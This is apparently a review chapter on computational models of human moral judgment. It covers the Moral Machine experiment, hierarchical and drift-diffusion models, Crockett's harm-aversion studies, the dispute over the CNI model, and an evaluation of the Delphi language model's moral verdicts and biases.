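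Simulated societies that started out impartial stayed impartial, even when people formed attachments mainly within their own group. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a "moral ratchet" and explain that impartial principles already cover members of one's own group. That explanation seems incomplete because, by their own formula, loving a neighbour more than one's principles require also leaves a gap between attachment and principle, and putting more weight on the group would help to close it. The ratchet also depends on the attachments being friendly, since in other runs a learner who came to hate a single outsider narrowed her values.

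### The Moral Machine experiment

The best-known data on how people weigh lives concern characteristics such as age and sex. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built a website showing a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five characters, drawn from 20 kinds that included a baby in a pushchair, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The website collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

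Visitors answered dilemmas in sessions of 13. One dilemma was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: men or women, young or old, fit or unfit, high or low status, humans or pets, and more or fewer lives. The program also randomly varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether the groups were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas, far more than an ordinary survey could cover.

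Awad and colleagues measured each preference as the probability that people spared one kind of character minus the probability that they spared the other, averaged over everything else in the scene. For age the difference was 0.49. Since one group always survives, people spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. People also favoured those who crossed legally, those with high status, fit people and women. They only slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers and staying on course over swerving. Among single characters, criminals ranked below dogs and above cats.

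The team grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their preferences and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for the young. The Southern cluster, made up of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence, had a stronger preference for the young, for women and for the fit, and a weaker one for humans over pets. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those in countries with more economic inequality distinguished more sharply between people of high and low status.

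Among the 492,921 people who completed a survey about themselves, age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made little difference to the weights, and none of the six reversed a preference. These characteristics are therefore a poor guide to a person's weights, though respondents may still have disagreed with each other.

### Forced choices, volunteers and certainty

The website gave people no way to say that a car should ignore age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed, and gave some of them the extra option of treating both groups equally. When the only options were to save the men or the women, 87.7% picked the women. In the group that could also pick equal treatment, 97.9% did. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether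 to save more lives or fewer.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues object to the wording of Bigman and Gray's questions. The first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. Bigman and Gray could as fairly have described the third as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. They had themselves tried a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With that wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, though 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

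The reply also presents unpublished data from the original website. After their 13 decisions, 585,531 visitors used sliders to set how much each factor should matter, with equality at the midpoint. Most settings matched the earlier results. People still clearly favoured humans, larger numbers, the young and those crossing legally, and the most common setting was equality for factors where the original preferences had been weak, such as gender and fitness. Status was the exception, as people had favoured higher-status characters in their choices but set the slider to equality. This evidence is weaker than the number of visitors suggests, because each slider started from an estimate based on the visitor's choices, which may have drawn the answers towards the original results.

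The conflict is partly only apparent. The choice formula depends only on differences between the available options, so a slight but consistent preference for saving women can decide most forced choices, even though the same person may much prefer a third option. The Moral Machine weights therefore describe reasonably well how people break ties, but they are a poor guide to which features people think a car should consider. The preference for saving more lives appears under every method, but the results for age differ. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equality, while the slider users favoured the young.

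The respondents were also volunteers, and Awad and colleagues acknowledge that they may not represent their countries and advise policymakers not to treat the results as the final word. They note that the clusters resemble established cultural maps and that economic conditions predict the answers. This shows that the data aren't mere noise, but the same patterns would appear if volunteers everywhere differed from their compatriots in the same way. Bigman and Gray, who criticise the study, provide better support for it. Their samples roughly matched the American and British populations, and when these people had to choose, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's, though there is no such check for the other countries.

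The scenes also left no uncertainty about who everyone was or who would die, which is unrealistic. Awad and colleagues concede this and say they needed the simplification to keep the project manageable. A modeller could multiply each weight by a probability, but the experiment doesn't show that people would do the same. The team also left out relatives, saying that their earlier work had found no strong effect of family ties. That finding is hard to reconcile with the judgments about Hank's brother, and without relatives in the scenes, the data can't be used to test the kinship weights in the recursive model.

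### Predicting a person from eight answers

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, applied the hierarchical approach to the Moral Machine. They first recoded the characters into 18 features, so that an old woman counts once as old and once as female. The probability that person *i* makes the car swerve follows from the difference in utility between the two outcomes, by the choice formula from the kidney studies with *b* = 1. An outcome's utility to her is a weighted sum of the features of those it spares, and her weights depend on her group:

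*u*<sub>i</sub>(outcome) = Σ<sub>d</sub> *w*<sub>id</sub>*F*<sub>d</sub>

*w*<sub>i</sub> ~ Normal(*w*<sup>g</sup>, Σ<sup>g</sup>)

In the first line, *F*<sub>d</sub> counts how often feature *d* occurs. In the second line, a person's weights are drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution around the group's average *w*<sup>g</sup>. The matrix Σ<sup>g</sup> describes how widely people differ on each weight and which weights are correlated. If people who care a lot about infants also tend to care about pregnant women, a person's choice about an infant helps predict their choice about a pregnant woman.

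In a simplified example with one weight, suppose a person's eight answers, taken alone, suggest a weight of 3 on youth, with a standard error of 2. In her group the average weight is 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Each figure counts in proportion to one over its squared uncertainty, so the combined estimate is (3/4 + 1/1) / (1/4 + 1/1) = 1.4, close to the group's average. With sixteen times as many answers suggesting the same weight, the standard error would fall to 0.5 and the estimate would rise to 2.6, closer to what her own answers suggest.

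Kim and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones. They drew samples of 4 to 128 people, fitted each model to everyone's first eight answers and predicted the remaining five.

| Model | What has a weight | Whose weights | Improves with more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Each of the 20 characters and the situation | One set for everybody | yes |
| Benchmark 2 | Abstract features | One set for everybody | yes |
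| Benchmark 3 | Abstract features | Separate for each person, no group | no |
| Hierarchical | Abstract features | Separate for each person, drawn from a group | yes |

The hierarchical model improved steadily as the sample grew and beat the benchmarks, though Kim and colleagues show the accuracies only in a graph, without percentages. It beat benchmark 2 because it lets people's weights differ, and benchmark 3 because it also uses information about the group, which helps because eight yes-or-no answers can't determine 18 separate weights. People also took longer to answer the dilemmas that the model predicted with less certainty. All the test questions came from the same kind of scene as the training questions, so it is unknown whether someone's weights on the Moral Machine would predict her view of, say, kidney allocation. Kim and colleagues suggest such a test.

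### Scientific regret minimization

A weighted sum can include only considerations a researcher has thought of. Researchers usually look for missing ones in the model's largest errors, but in a huge data set these errors are often flukes. In one Moral Machine dilemma, a car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. Over 99% of 649 respondents let the people die. In 44 closely similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26% did, so changing a theory to fit the odd case would make it worse.

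Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, propose comparing the readable model with a neural network's predictions instead of with the raw answers. The network isn't constrained by a theory, and with enough data it learns the regularities in people's choices. It predicted 17% for the odd dilemma. If the network predicts a case well and the readable model doesn't, the readable model's error was avoidable. The method tries to minimise these avoidable errors, or "regret".

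Let *f* be the true rate at which people make a choice, *y* the observed rate, which is *f* plus noise with variance σ<sup>2</sup>, and *g* the readable model's prediction. Then the average of (*y* − *g*)<sup>2</sup> equals the average of (*f* − *g*)<sup>2</sup> plus σ<sup>2</sup>, so noise inflates the readable model's apparent errors. Replacing *y* with the network's prediction removes σ<sup>2</sup> but adds the network's own errors. This helps once there is enough data to make those errors smaller than the noise. Because *f* is unknown, Agrawal and colleagues assume there is enough data when the network predicts held-out choices better than the readable model does.

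Agrawal and colleagues used about 15 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their starting model gave each kind of character a utility and added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. Its clearest errors came when the car was heading for a person crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal crossing legally. In one such case, the model predicted that 70% would let the person die, the network predicted 27%, and the true figure was 30%. The two penalties together had outweighed the difference in utility between the human and the animal. The researchers therefore added a separate principle of saving humans over animals, regardless of other features. After a similar error involving age, they added all six contrasts the website had used to build its dilemmas. In later rounds, they added contrasts such as doctors or pregnant women against other people, and then combinations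 of features.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Penalties only | 63.0% |
| Character utilities only | 71.9% |
| Both (starting model) | 75.6% |
| With the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts | 76.4% |
| With combinations of two features | 76.4% |
| With combinations of three features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The final model matches the network's accuracy and still lets a reader inspect every weight, but the whole search gained only 1.2 percentage points. The six contrasts were also part of the website's design, so finding them is more a check on the method than a discovery about morality. The subtler findings are more interesting, and Agrawal and colleagues tested three of them in new experiments, with predictions registered in advance and 2,086 recruits:

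- People save criminals less often than other humans when the alternative is a dog. The gap was 11 to 28 percentage points, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant. A low utility for criminals was already in the model, so Agrawal and colleagues infer that respondents also deny them the general priority of humans over animals.
- Children who cross illegally on their own get more leniency than children who do so with an adult. Three of the four predicted differences reached significance.
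- When there is no crossing signal and the car is heading for a man or a large person, people treat him almost as if he were crossing illegally. Women and athletes in the same position get the benefit of the doubt. All four predicted differences reached significance.

The 80.4% in the table comes from looking up the most common answer to each dilemma in the same data, so it somewhat overestimates what a model could achieve on new answers. It is a noise ceiling only for models that use information about the dilemma and none about the person. As in the kidney studies, much of the remaining error may be disagreement between people. Adding principles about the dilemmas would not remove that error, but individual weights like those of Kim and colleagues might.

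A search of this kind also can't find a consideration missing from the network's inputs, which here were the characters, the lanes and the crossing signals. It is further limited by its data, which come from respondents who were forced to choose whom to save. These respondents consistently gave women the benefit of the doubt, and the method rightly detects this, but more than nine in ten of Bigman and Gray's participants said that a car should ignore gender altogether.

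## Separating the processes behind an answer

Two people can refuse to push the man in Footbridge for different reasons. One may think it wrong to kill him even to save five, while the other may prefer to stay out of it. A model fitted only to their answers on such cases treats them the same. To tell them apart, researchers also need something else, such as a theory of how people learn, response times, or answers to extra versions of each case.

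### Values attached to actions and to outcomes

In Joshua Greene's account of the trolley judgments, an automatic emotional reaction to up-close violence turns people against the push in Footbridge, while reasoning about the number of lives favours the sacrifice in both Footbridge and Switch. Some evidence fits this account. People are more likely to refuse the sacrifice when a second task occupies their attention, and patients with damage to a brain region that brings feelings into decisions are less likely to refuse it in cases like Footbridge.

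The psychologist Fiery Cushman, who worked with Hauser on the 2007 web survey, proposes that one of the two processes attaches value directly to actions, such as hitting, and the other to outcomes, such as a broken nose. He thinks "emotion" and "reason" are the wrong labels for them. Knowing that five is more than one moves nobody to act unless they also care about the five, and an emotional reaction that distinguishes a push from a switch has to draw on detailed information about the act.

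He takes the idea from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions on the basis of past rewards. A model-based algorithm stores a map of which action leads where, and searches the map for the best result. A model-free algorithm has no map. It stores one number for each action in each situation, and after every attempt it moves that number part of the way towards the reward *r* that followed:

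*V*<sub>new</sub> = *V*<sub>old</sub> + η(*r* − *V*<sub>old</sub>)

The learning rate η is between 0 and 1. Suppose a child starts with a value of 0 for pushing people, and each push leads to tears and a scolding worth −10. With η = 0.2, the value falls to −2, then −3.6, then −4.9. The stored number doesn't include why pushing is bad. For the same reason, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food will, under some conditions, keep pressing after it has eaten its fill.

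In the trolley cases, the outcome-based process assigns a higher value to sacrificing one person to save five in both Switch and Footbridge. The action-based process assigns a negative value to pushing, because pushing has usually ended badly, but a neutral value to flipping a switch. The two processes therefore conflict only in Footbridge. Cushman cites evidence that people can also learn such values by watching others or being told what happens, so the negative value need not come from having pushed someone off a bridge.

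The theory can also explain why people accept the sacrifice more readily in Loop than in Footbridge, which neither Mikhail's rules nor the Bayesian model of intentions could do. Cushman treats choosing a subgoal as a kind of action with its own learned value, and the subgoal "harm a person" has usually turned out badly. Footbridge requires both that subgoal and a shove, Loop requires only the subgoal, and Switch requires neither. Because learned values come in degrees, the theory predicts how the three cases rank in acceptability without forbidding any of them. The brain circuits involved mainly learn values for doing something, so the theory also explains why giving someone poison triggers more aversion than withholding an antidote.

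The most direct evidence comes from harmless acts that look harmful. Cushman and colleagues asked people to fire a fake gun at someone, or to hit a "leg" with a hammer, knowing it was a plastic pipe under a trouser leg. Their blood vessels constricted more, a sign of aversion, when they did these things than when they watched someone else do them or made similar movements with no pretend victim. Nobody expected an injury, and watching should bring an injury to mind just as well as doing, so people seem to be reacting to performing the action itself.

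In other studies, participants rated how upset they would feel about performing harmless actions that resemble violence, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and about seeing someone get hurt, such as a footballer breaking a leg. Distress at the actions strongly predicted disapproval of sacrifices in moral dilemmas, even when the two tasks were two years apart, while distress at the injuries predicted it weakly or not at all.

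What the theory doesn't settle is which description of an act carries the value. Pushing the man is also "harming a person" and "saving several lives", and a modeller who can choose the description after seeing the judgments can explain almost anything. Mikhail's trees had the same problem. Cushman does make one risky prediction, that people will think it less wrong to push someone with one's buttocks than with one's hands, because it is a less typical way to do harm, even if the contact and force are equal. Mikhail's definition of battery gives no reason to expect a difference. Cushman left the test to future research. (Whether a reaction with this kind of history deserves any trust is a separate question.)

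Patricia Lockwood and colleagues tested the learning mechanism directly. Participants learned by experience how to avoid painful electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. According to Neuroscience News' *Automatic Decision-Making Prevents Us Harming Others*, they relied more on model-free learning when the stranger was at risk. So people seem to attach values to actions when they learn to avoid harming others. This does not establish that the same process explains judgments about Footbridge, where the story states every outcome in advance.

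### The price of a stranger's pain

Molly Crockett and her colleagues measured how people weigh harm to others in choices with real consequences. PsyPost's *Most people would rather harm themselves than others for profit* (2014) describes their first experiment, with 80 pairs of strangers. One member of each pair, the decider, made 150 to 160 choices, such as between seven shocks for £10 and ten shocks for £15. The decider always got the money, but in half the choices the other person would get the shocks. The choices were secret, and at the end the experimenters carried out one of them.

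The model of these choices needs only the extra money Δ*m* and the extra shocks Δ*s* that come with the more harmful option. Its value to the decider is

*V* = (1 − κ)Δ*m* − κΔ*s*

where κ is the harm-aversion parameter. At κ = 0, the decider accepts any number of shocks for a profit. As κ approaches 1, no amount of money is enough. The model estimates κ separately for shocks to oneself and shocks to the other person, and the choice formula from the kidney studies turns *V* into a probability.

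A decider is indifferent when *V* is zero, which happens at a price of κ/(1 − κ) per shock. In the first experiment, deciders gave up an average of 20p to prevent each shock to themselves and 40p to prevent each shock to a stranger. The table converts these prices into κ, with money in pounds, and applies the model to an offer of £3 for ten extra shocks.

| Who gets the shocks | Price per shock | κ | *V* of the offer | Chance of accepting (*b* = 1) |
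|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | 20p | 0.17 | 0.83 | 70% |
| Stranger | 40p | 0.29 | −0.71 | 33% |

In most theories of altruism, people value others' welfare no more than their own, so Crockett and her colleagues call the result "hyperaltruistic".

People also wanted more money to add a shock than they would pay to prevent one: 30p against 20p when they received the shock themselves, and 50p against 40p when the stranger did. The model in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) accounts for this by multiplying every loss, whether of money or from added shocks, by a further parameter λ. The price for accepting a shock is then λ<sup>2</sup> times the price for preventing one. The averages above imply a λ of about 1.1 to 1.2, so people count losses slightly more than equal gains. Without λ, this general dislike of losses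 would appear in the model as a change in concern about pain.

The 2015 experiments measured how two drugs affected the model's separate parameters. In one, 89 people took either a placebo or citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin. In the other, 86 people took a placebo or levodopa, which raises dopamine. The model correctly predicted 84 to 85% of choices. Citalopram raised the price of a shock to oneself from 35p to 60p and of a shock to the other person from 44p to 73p. Levodopa had no significant effect on either price but narrowed the gap between them. Neither drug changed people's pain thresholds or λ.

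Crockett and colleagues conclude that serotonin affects aversion to harm in general, while dopamine affects the priority people give to others over themselves. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than their conclusion suggests. A direct test found no significant difference between the two drugs' effects on that priority (*p* = 0.15), so citalopram, the serotonin drug, may also affect it.

The parameter κ is only an exchange rate between money and pain, so a high κ for strangers could mean either that their pain counts for more or that money earned by hurting them counts for less. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) describes a brain-imaging study that tried to distinguish these explanations. In more hyperaltruistic people, a region that responds to profit was less active when the profit came from shocking someone else than when it came from shocking themselves.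 The study found no region whose response to others' pain, compared with one's own, varied with hyperaltruism. These results support the idea that people devalue money earned by hurting others.

A later result fits less well with the idea that people only devalue dirty money. In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, 80 people chose between options that involved either gaining money or losing it. The gap between self and other appeared with gains and vanished with losses, because people's sensitivity to the other person's shocks changed relative to their sensitivity to their own. If they only devalued dirty money, their relative sensitivity to money should have changed instead, but it showed no significant change.

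The gap also depends on the kind of sacrifice. Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017) replicated the gap in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, but found that people were reluctant to suffer pain for someone else's benefit. Crockett's deciders were concerned about shocks, yet they gave only 20% of their winnings to charity. The parameter therefore measures a reluctance to profit from hurting people, which is narrower than altruism.

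People might judge such choices differently from how they make them. Yu and colleagues report that participants judging other people's choices in the same task assigned more blame for more shocks and less when the profit was larger. Blame thus seems to depend on the same two quantities as the choices did.

### What response times add

Deciders hesitated longer when someone else would get the shocks, and the most altruistic hesitated longest. They could have slowed down because they were thinking harder about morality, because the two options were close in value, or because they wanted to avoid mistakes. A drift-diffusion model can distinguish these causes because it predicts both the choice and how long it takes.

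The model assumes that a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options. The running total starts midway between two thresholds, one for each answer, and the person responds when it reaches either of them. The drift rate *v* is the average speed at which the total moves towards the better-supported answer. The distance between the thresholds, *a*, measures caution, since a wider gap requires more evidence. A third parameter covers the time needed to see the options and press a button. If the noise has a standard size, the chance *P* of reaching the better-supported answer and the average time to reach it are

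*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*av*))

time = *a*(2*P* − 1) / (2*v*)

Suppose one person has *a* = 1 and *v* = 2, and another has *a* = 2 and *v* = 1. Both reach the better-supported answer 88% of the time, so we could not tell them apart from their choices alone. But the first takes 0.19 seconds on average and the second 0.76 seconds, not counting the time needed to see the question and press a key.

The equation for *P* is the choice formula from the kidney studies in another form. If the drift rate is the difference in utility multiplied by a constant *k*, then *b* equals *a* × *k*. The consistency parameter *b* therefore combines caution with efficiency in using evidence, and researchers can use response times to separate the two. In *Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma*, Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues applied this approach to 6,500 Moral Machine decisions by 500 people. Their model,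 in which the drift depends on a weighted sum of abstract moral features, predicted both choices and response times.

Crockett and colleagues examined the hesitation over other people's shocks in trials where each person was nearly indifferent between the options. Levodopa reduced the extra time people took when deciding for others, but did not change how much faster they became as the options moved apart in value. That suggests the slowing has a separate cause. One candidate is uncertainty about how much the shocks hurt someone else, which would also be a reason to choose fewer shocks. Because Crockett and colleagues did not fit a drift-diffusion model, it is unclear whether deciders set a wider threshold for others or accumulated evidence more slowly.

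### The same model with different brain activity

If one drift-diffusion model describes moral and non-moral choices equally well, there may be nothing special about moral choice. Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues tested this by scanning the brains of 53 students as they compared pairs of photographs of social situations, including robbery, domestic abuse and sport (*Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, *PLOS Biology*, October 2026). In some blocks the students chose the picture that showed the worse moral violation, and in others the picture that covered more of its grey background.

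Before the scan, each student rated every picture for moral severity and size. Zhu and colleagues had edited the pictures so that the two ratings were unrelated. They defined the conflict in a pair as 100% minus the difference between the pictures, so two equally severe pictures had the highest moral conflict. A "correct" moral choice was one that matched the student's own earlier rating, so accuracy measured consistency.

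Students were slower and less accurate when the relevant conflict was high, but irrelevant conflict had no detectable effect. Zhu and colleagues compared four drift-diffusion models. In both tasks, the best model had a fixed threshold and a drift rate proportional to the difference between the pictures. Students who were cautious in one task also tended to be cautious in the other (a correlation of 0.54), and their efficiency in using evidence was also correlated across tasks (0.45).

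As moral conflict rose, brain activity increased in the back part of the right temporoparietal junction, an area associated with thinking about other people's minds, and in two parts of the prefrontal cortex. As perceptual conflict rose, activity increased in visual areas and decreased in a neighbouring, more forward part of the temporoparietal junction. No region responded significantly to both kinds of conflict, although activity linked to response time was largely the same in the two tasks.

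In Marr's terms, the tasks seem to share an algorithm but not a physical mechanism. Zhu and colleagues take this as support for the view that evolution shaped specialised brain processes for social life. The evidence for a shared algorithm is weaker than it looks, because drift-diffusion models fit a wide range of two-way choices, and all four candidate models were drift-diffusion models. The model also uses the students' severity ratings as inputs, so it describes how they compared two wrongs but not how they recognised a robbery as wrong, which is where most moral theories differ.

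The comparison task limits the second half because judging who did something worse requires understanding people and their intentions, while judging an area does not. The brain differences could reflect social understanding in general. Zhu and colleagues avoided social comparison tasks, such as judging gender or race from faces, because those might trigger moral thinking, and they call for comparisons with other kinds of non-moral judgment. A task such as choosing which picture shows the more surprised person might help.

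### Consequences, norms and inaction

Drift-diffusion models still don't explain how the two people who refuse to push differ. Someone can refuse because a norm forbids killing or because they dislike intervening, and in Footbridge both lead to the same answer. Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues address this in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* with the CNI model, whose three parameters are sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N), and a preference for inaction regardless of either (I).

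The model assumes a fixed sequence. With probability C, a person gives the answer with the better consequences. Otherwise, with probability N, the person follows the norm. If neither happens, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

Suppose a norm forbids an act whose benefits exceed its costs, as in the usual dilemmas. A person can arrive at acting in two ways. Consequences may decide the answer, which has probability C. Or neither consequences nor the norm decides it and the person acts anyway, which has probability (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). Following the norm leads to refusal, so it adds nothing. The total is

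P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

With C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.6, this is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.44.

One such number cannot determine three parameters, so fitting the model requires dilemmas that combine norms and consequences in all four ways. For example, a doctor might have to decide whether to reveal a patient's diagnosis against his wishes, or whether to stop a colleague from revealing it. In each case, revealing it would either prevent a deadly outbreak or merely spare a few people a cold.

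| Possible act | Effect of revealing | Norm | Consequences | Chance of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | Prevents outbreak | Against acting | For acting | 44% |
| Reveal | Prevents colds | Against acting | Against acting | 14% |
| Stop colleague | Prevents colds | For acting | For acting | 79% |
| Stop colleague | Prevents outbreak | For acting | Against acting | 49% |

We can calculate the parameters from these percentages. Better consequences raise the chance of acting by 30 percentage points (from 14% to 44%), so C is 0.3. A norm in favour of acting raises it by 35 points (from 14% to 49%). This increase equals (1 − C)N, so N is 0.5. The model also makes the testable prediction that better consequences add the same 30 points when the norm favours acting, and here they do (from 49% to 79%).

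The three people in the next table each sacrifice one person to save several 44% of the time in the usual dilemmas. Their differences appear only in the other versions.

| | Norm against, consequences for | Both against | Both for | Norm for, consequences against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0.3, N = 0.5, I = 0.6 | 44% | 14% | 79% | 49% |
| C = 0, N = 0, I = 0.56 | 44% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| C = 0.44, N = 1 | 44% | 0% | 100% | 56% |

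The person in the middle row ignores both norms and consequences. A psychologist who used only the usual dilemmas would rate all three people as equally utilitarian.

The same ambiguity affects experiments. When a distracting task makes people refuse sacrifices more often, it may have weakened their attention to consequences, strengthened their attachment to norms, or made them more passive. Gawronski and colleagues used the model in eight studies of gender, mental load, question wording and psychopathy, and concluded that the field should reassess its dominant theoretical assumptions. *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng's review of the research that followed, adds that the model's dilemmas are plausible and based on real events, which answers the common complaint that trolley problems are unrealistic.

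In a study by Ng, Luke and Gawronski that PsyPost describes, participants who thought about reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms. If reflection mainly served to count lives, as Greene's contrast between emotion and reasoning suggests, it should have raised C. But the experimenters did not control which reasons people thought of, so it is unclear what kind of reasoning produced the effect.

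### The dispute over the CNI model

Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin rejected the CNI model in 2020, criticising its assumptions, its dilemmas and the robustness of its results. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) defended it in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* as a way to separate several influences that the usual dilemmas confound. Baron and Goodwin replied in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, accepting that separating these influences is the model's main contribution but maintaining that it does not do so reliably.

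Baron and Goodwin's main objection concerns dilemmas in which norms and consequences agree. The model needs a substantial number of people to go against both, because it estimates I, a supposedly general preference for inaction, from these "perverse" responses, as they call them. In the doctor example, 14% act when both are against it and 21% fail to act when both favour it. I is the share of these perverse responses that are failures to act, 21/(14 + 21) = 0.6. Baron and Goodwin therefore doubt that the design measures a general preference for inaction well.

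They suspect that many of these answers are not perverse. A participant might think a different norm applies, or expect worse consequences than the researchers intended. Someone who thinks patients have no right to hide an infection would reveal the diagnosis even to prevent colds, and the model would count this against their sensitivity to norms. If people with psychopathic traits interpret ambiguous stories differently, they could appear less sensitive to norms or consequences than they are.

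Critics also question the assumed order of the processes. People might instead check the norm first and consider consequences only if the norm does not settle the matter. With N = 0.35, C = 0.46 and I = 0.6, this reversed model gives the same four percentages as the original. Any set of values in one version can be converted into values in the other that give the same percentages, so no amount of data from these four kinds of dilemma can show which order is right.

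The order still affects the conclusions. Suppose the norm-first version is correct and a second group of people differs from the first only in being half as sensitive to norms, so that N is 0.175. A researcher who fits the standard model will find a lower N in the second group (0.28 instead of 0.50) but also a higher C (0.38 instead of 0.30). C rises only because of the order the model assumes, since both groups are equally sensitive to consequences.

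A defender of the model can point out that I and the raw effects are the same in either order. The raw effects are 30 points for consequences and 35 for norms in the first group, and would be 38 and 17.5 in the second. A researcher who reported them alongside C and N would at least let readers see how much depends on the assumed sequence. Evidence about the sequence itself has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from response times or from experiments that reveal the norm and the consequences one after the other.

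The objection about ambiguous stories is easier to test. After each dilemma, researchers could ask participants which option they thought had better consequences and which one the relevant norm supported. If the link between psychopathy and the parameters disappeared when the analysis used participants' own interpretations, Baron and Goodwin would be right about it.

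## Language models compared with human judges

Baron and Goodwin's complaint about ambiguous stories applies to most of the models described so far, because a researcher codes each story and hopes that participants read it the same way. A language model takes the story itself as input. Some researchers have trained a language model on recorded moral judgments, while others have asked a general-purpose chatbot the questions from psychology experiments.

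### How Delphi learned

The best-known model trained on moral judgments is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. It takes a short description of an act, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and returns a short verdict, such as "it's bad" (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021).

They started from a network with 11 billion parameters that had already learned from general text and then from common-sense questions. They continued its training on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million situations paired with people's judgments. For each pair, the network assigns a probability to the judgment a person gave, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce

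−Σ<sub>n</sub> log *p*(*j*<sub>n</sub> | *s*<sub>n</sub>)

where *s*<sub>n</sub> is the situation and *j*<sub>n</sub> the recorded judgment. This is the maximum-likelihood fitting used for the kidney models, with far more parameters. If a person wrote "it's rude" and the network gave that answer a probability of 10%, the pair adds 2.3 to the sum. Raising the probability to 80% cuts this to 0.22. The team made 400,000 such adjustments, each based on 16 pairs.

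In this procedure, the network has to learn from examples that killing a bear is wrong, that killing it to save a child is okay, and that killing it to please a child is wrong. The procedure includes no explicit reference to harm, intention or consent.

The 1.7 million training pairs contain fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgments, because many are variations of the same rule. About 1.45 million of them come from one earlier collection, in which crowdworkers had written 292,000 rules of thumb, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5am. Jiang and colleagues made several training examples from each rule by rephrasing it as a question, adding context or reversing the judgment. These variations train the network to handle different wordings.

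### What the accuracy figures measure

In 2021 the Delphi team reported an accuracy of 92.1% for its model. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, scored 52.3% without examples and 83.9% at best. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the revised account by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues from 2025, reports 92.8% for Delphi on examples held out of its training and 79.5% for the later GPT-4. OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-3 and GPT-4 several times.

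These accuracies depend heavily on the scoring. The 92.8% comes from showing Delphi's answers to crowdworkers and counting an answer as correct if most of three evaluators found it plausible. That is easier than predicting what someone would have said unprompted, because a question can have several plausible answers. When Delphi had to sort acts into good, bad and discretionary (up to the individual), it matched the recorded label 80.4% of the time. Merging "good" with "discretionary" raised this to 93.5%, but always giving the more common of the two remaining labels would score 66%. Many of the items also seem easy, since a version trained on a thousandth of the data reached 86.9%.

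A smaller test is more informative because, like the paired switch cases in the trolley surveys, it tests whether the model responds to the features people respond to. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by starting from a simple act and adding context step by step. Mowing the lawn late at night is rude, for example, but not if you live in the middle of nowhere. Delphi got 88.7% of these right, compared with 72.6% for GPT-3 after it had seen 30 examples. When added context shifted people's judgment, Delphi's always moved in the same direction and matched the size of the shift in 74.5% of cases.

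The revised account also reports that Delphi rejected 1.3% of the claims made by combining 38 statements of human rights with 213 social groups. The rejected claims were most often about poor or homeless people or people from regions in conflict. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the rejection rate to 0.2%, so some of the rejections may have described the world as it is. Delphi also called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive. Its training judgments came mainly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

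### Describing norms and issuing them

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue that a system like Delphi, which makes moral judgments, would be unsafe however accurate it became. Some of their objections concern the data. Delphi answers "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, though this is unhealthy rather than immoral. The descriptions of situations also leave out most of the context, and people resolve dilemmas differently when they act them out in virtual reality than when they read them.

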